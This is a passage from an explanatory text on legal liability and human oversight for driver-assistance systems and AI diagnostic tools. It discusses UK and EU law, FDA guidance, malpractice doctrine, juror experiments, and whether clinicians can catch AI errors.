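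The regulation treats the driver as responsible throughout but requires the manufacturer to help the driver fulfil that role. The manufacturer must provide clear, free and accessible information about what the system does, its limits and what the driver has to do. It must not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do. The car must check that the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and respond safely if the driver still does nothing. It must also lock the driver out of the system after repeated or prolonged inattention. Later amendments allow hands-free driving on motorways, which makes monitoring the driver's eyes more important.

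These duties match several of the complaints in the Benavides case. A lockout for the rest of the journey would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on the night of the crash, because he had already had one strikeout on that drive. The duty to inform would probably have helped less, because he had not read the information he already had. In Europe, who pays after a crash depends on national law and the EU's general product liability rules, not on the regulation.

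The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that can drive themselves without anyone monitoring them. The government must authorise such a car, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who does not commit an offence if the car speeds or drives carelessly while driving itself. The user must still take over when the car issues a valid request, and loses this protection once the time allowed runs out. Users also remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

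Under a 2018 Act, when an insured self-driving car causes a crash, the insurer pays the victims and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to prove a software defect before getting paid. The insurer can refuse to compensate a user if the sole cause of the accident was that user's negligence in switching on the system at the wrong time.

None of this protection would have covered McGee, because his car required constant supervision and so would not qualify as self-driving under the Act. He would have remained liable as an ordinary driver. The Act does address the confusion at issue in his case. Marketing a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself is an offence unless the car is authorised to do so. Many of the Act's provisions need further regulations, and the government has planned to have the full scheme running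 in the second half of 2027.

Neither the UN regulation nor the British Act requires drivers to take a course on the system they are using. The regulation obliges makers to offer information, which drivers can ignore. Under the Act, a user-in-charge does not have to supervise the system constantly but may still have to take over after reading for an hour, and the Act requires no practice at this beyond what an ordinary driving licence demands.

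## Duties and liability for diagnostic and other high-risk tools

Unlike most drivers, who choose their own cars, doctors often use tools that a hospital chose for them. A wrong AI-assisted diagnosis can therefore raise questions about the responsibility of the clinician, the hospital and the developer.

In the earlier example, a doctor follows a tool's suggestion of pneumonia although the chart records a swollen calf and no fever. Suppose the patient dies of the blood clot the doctor missed. The developer's tests had shown that the tool often ranked pneumonia above a clot, and the instructions mentioned this on page 40. The hospital gave its doctors an hour's training on the tool but did not cover this weakness.

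### The clinician who accepted the advice

The family would normally sue the doctor for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. They have to prove that she owed the patient a duty, fell below the standard of care and so caused the death. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in similar circumstances. Each side usually calls other doctors as expert witnesses to describe it.

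The tool's advice is one of those circumstances, but not a defence in itself. An expert would ask whether a competent doctor would have read the chart and tested for a clot. Breathlessness with a swollen calf is a textbook sign of a clot, so the doctor would probably lose on this point. She would have a much better case if the chart had contained no such sign, because a reasonable decision can still turn out wrong. The family would also have to show that prompt treatment would probably have saved the patient.

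Automation bias creates a problem for any standard based on what doctors usually do, because if most competent doctors would have followed the tool, an expert could honestly testify that following it was normal. Since *Bolitho* (1997), English judges have been able to reject such evidence and find a common practice negligent if it does not withstand logical analysis. American courts have traditionally given more weight to professional custom, though many also ask whether the custom was reasonable.

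The clinician's role also varies between countries. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, notes that in the United States a physician signs the final report on an ultrasound scan, while in Britain a suitably qualified sonographer may sign it alone. Elnaeem adds that no framework currently transfers any of this accountability to software. However, the companies that make and buy the software have duties of their own.

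### The hospital that bought the tool

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Many American doctors are independent contractors, however, so their patients often need to show that the hospital breached a duty of its own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court listed four such duties: keeping facilities and equipment safe and adequate, choosing competent doctors, overseeing the people who treat patients at the hospital, and adopting and enforcing adequate rules for patient care.

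Courts can apply this list to AI without inventing a new duty. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool should find out whether it works on patients like its own, decide who may use it, and train and supervise those people. In the example, the hospital had the developer's warning and failed to pass it on. The hospital is still at fault even if, as it could argue, any doctor should have read the chart with or without training.

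The family might find it harder to prove that better training would have saved the patient. Planted errors misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course, so a court could doubt that one more sentence in an hour's lesson would have changed the outcome. Practice on cases in which the tool missed a clot might have changed it, but no trial has tested such practice on clinicians in enough detail to settle the question. A claim about workload could be easier to prove. If the hospital allowed four minutes per patient, the family could argue that no amount of training would have given the doctor time to open the chart.

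### The developer and the learned intermediary

The developer owes the patient a reasonably safe design and adequate warnings. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, American courts apply the learned-intermediary doctrine, which requires the maker to warn the clinician rather than the patient. The clinician knows the patient's history, can weigh the risks and decides what to prescribe. A maker that has adequately warned the clinician has met its duty to warn, even if the patient never heard about the danger.

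If courts treat the diagnostic tool the same way, the parties would first dispute whether a sentence on page 40 was an adequate warning, and then dispute causation. If the doctor testifies that she never reads instructions, or would have followed the tool anyway, the claim normally fails because a clearer warning would have changed nothing. Tesla made a similar argument about the manual that George McGee had not read.

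The doctrine fits AI tools imperfectly because the clinician may not have chosen the tool or received its instructions. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a case about a surgical robot, shows one way to deal with this. In 2008 a surgeon in Washington State performed his first unsupervised operation with the robot on an obese patient, although the maker had advised surgeons to start with simpler cases. The patient suffered serious complications and died four years later. A jury found for the maker. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that the maker also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons were ready to use it.

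The ruling applies a Washington statute and does not bind other states, but its reasoning suits AI well. A single doctor can only try to remember a warning, but a hospital can use it to train everyone who uses the tool.

American courts disagree about whether software is a "product", which affects whether a patient can use product liability law. A patient's options also depend on how regulators reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the most demanding form of federal device review blocks many claims under state law. Most AI devices reach the market through a lighter review that generally leaves such claims open.

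### Software that a clinician can check

Some decision aids reach American doctors without review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on the theory that the doctor can check them. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance that explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

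Software is exempt from regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from the kind of medical information doctors exchange, including symptoms, certain test results and published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. The maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

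A mammography tool therefore remains a device however well its output is explained. The pneumonia tool might not count as a device if it uses only symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that its maker describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The agency wants makers to put the information that matters most for the decision first, which is hard to reconcile with placing an important warning deep in the documentation.

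The FDA recognises that automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission, and says the bias increases when a decision is urgent because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems. The agency would not enforce the device rules against this software if it met the other conditions, but would regulate it if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke also remains a device. A clot in the lung can kill within hours, so the agency might well regulate the pneumonia tool if its maker sold it for emergency patients.

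The 2026 guidance is more permissive about software that gives a single answer. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Faruq and Deoras apply this exception to a tool that shows one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But the tool may be wrong about the alternatives. If it wrongly excluded the clot, the doctor would see only pneumonia, whereas a list with the clot second might have prompted her to look at the patient's leg.

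The FDA supports its claim about urgency by citing one 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings, who later testified for the plaintiffs in the Benavides case. That is weak support for a national rule, although there is much more evidence for the general concern about automation bias. A bigger weakness is that doctors who have time to check may not do so. The AI-trained physicians averaged more than 12 minutes per case, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends and makes possible. The FDA adds only that developers may "in some cases" need usability tests to find out whether their design meets it.

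### Who must do what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between a system's provider, usually its developer, and its deployer, such as a hospital. The main duties concern high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices, as well as tools for selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must supply instructions that set out the system's capabilities and the limits of its performance. Under the Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

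The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

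In the example, these rules would require the developer to disclose the weakness with clots and the hospital to prepare its doctors to deal with it. The rules require authority and support as well as training, and a doctor with four minutes per patient arguably lacks the support she needs, however good her course was. These articles give an employed doctor no separate duty, so her responsibility would still come from professional rules and national law.

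Most of these rules are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (any AI system) | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Instructions, oversight and trained overseers for listed uses such as recruitment and credit | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
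| The same duties for medical devices and other regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

From 2 February 2025, the literacy duty required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that national authorities were due to start enforcing it on 3 August 2026. A week before that date, the amendment reduced it to a duty to "support the development" of literacy. Organisations must still take account of their staff's knowledge and the context in which they use AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

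The legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and placed a particular burden on smaller ones. That is a fair point about a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. But under the looser literacy duty, a hospital might comply by giving its doctors an hour's general course, even if none of them could recognise the tool's errors afterwards.

The high-risk rules will not cover some tools even after 2028. If a developer puts a model on the market before the rules start to apply, the model is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and the developer can go on selling new copies of the old design. A private hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic tool in 2029 without the hospital or the developer having these duties. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

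The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people as well as the Act does. In those areas it can limit the provider's duties on instructions and oversight, but not the hospital's duty to assign trained overseers. EU medical device law already requires makers to describe remaining risks and any special training that users need.

### The new Product Liability Directive

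The AI Act imposes fines but does not compensate patients. The Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, which leaves patients with national negligence law and the EU's rules on defective products. A new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products, so they would govern a claim over a tool the hospital already uses.

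The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

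A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions and warnings as well as its design and foreseeable use, so an inadequate warning can help make it defective. But according to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot by themselves make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. A developer therefore could not rely on the warning on page 40 alone if a competent design would have kept the clot on the list.

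A single wrong diagnosis does not prove a defect, because the public cannot expect a diagnostic tool to be right every time. The family would need to show that this tool missed clots more often, or in more obvious cases, than people were entitled to expect. The developer holds most of that evidence. A court can order the developer to disclose it and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the family shows is likely, although the developer can rebut the presumption.

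Under the directive, a doctor's negligence does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective tool owes the patient, whereas under Florida law Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital or doctor under national law, but the patient does not have to wait for that dispute to end. The manufacturer therefore has much less to gain financially from blaming the doctor in the patient's own case.

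### How jurors judge the doctor

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor met the standard of care. Two experiments have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice.

Tobia and co-workers (2021) had a representative sample of 2,000 American adults each read one of four short stories. In each story, a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation of either standard or unusual treatment, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not improve their judgement of the doctor in the same way.

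This pattern suggests that people give a doctor credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI. When the AI recommends standard care, a doctor who accepts the advice gets both kinds of credit, and one who rejects it gets neither. When the AI recommends nonstandard care, the doctor can get only one. Tobia and co-workers concluded that liability is unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI and may even encourage it.

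Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied missed findings instead of treatments. They had about 1,300 American adults judge a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

| AI's role in the story | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
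| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Overruling a correct AI raised the share of people who found the radiologist at fault by 13 to 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. Blame did not fall significantly when the AI had missed the same thing. Other participants, who were also told how often the AI was wrong, blamed the radiologist less, most clearly in the brain bleed case.

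The findings give radiologists a reason to follow the AI whenever it marks a scan. Suppose it marks 100 scans and only five show cancer. A radiologist who recalled all 100 patients would never have to explain to a jury why she had overruled a correct alert, but 95 people would have needless tests. Those patients are much less likely to sue than patients whose cancer was missed. Fear of a lawsuit therefore makes the radiologist less willing to override alerts, but no better at telling which are wrong. Relying on the AI when it marks nothing gives her no similar legal protection, so she still has good reason to examine unmarked scans.

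Both experiments asked individuals to react to a few paragraphs. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case together, and many claims settle before they reach a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way people's sympathies lean than of how often doctors would lose.

### Whether the overseer will catch the error

The FDA's fourth criterion and the AI Act both rely on a prepared person to notice when a system is wrong. Critics doubt this is realistic. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws do not define what adequate supervision involves or what skills overseers need. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that systems become harder to supervise as they grow more accurate, because people trust them more, and that Article 14 does not seriously address this.

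In a broader criticism published in 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for flawed systems to front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

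Defenders can answer that the law does not expect overseers to catch everything. Under Article 14, oversight aims to "prevent or minimise" risks, especially those that remain after other safeguards. Imperfect supervision can still be worthwhile. The pathologists who examined throat tissue, for example, missed fewer cancers with AI than without it. Human oversight also lets a patient whose treatment goes wrong ask a named doctor for reasons, which an accuracy figure cannot provide.

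These replies show that a human overseer can be useful, but they don't show that having one makes a particular system safe. Suppose a tool gives a wrong answer for 20 patients in every 1,000. An overseer who catches 90% of the errors misses two, while one who catches 30% misses 14. The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment were much closer to the 30% overseer. Neither the FDA guidance nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a developer can cite human oversight as a safeguard without knowing how many errors it stops.

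The AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent, trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Skitka's experiment with pairs of students showed that adding a second person does not guarantee an independent judgment, but separate checks may work better if neither person knows what the other decided.

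Regulators could ask developers and hospitals to measure oversight directly by giving trained clinicians a realistic mixture of right and wrong output and recording how much of each they reject. Some hospitals might avoid such a test for fear that a patient's lawyer would use a poor result against them, so regulators would probably have to make it compulsory. A hospital that had tested the pneumonia tool this way would have known how often its doctors missed a clot, and a court could ask what the hospital had done to reduce those errors.
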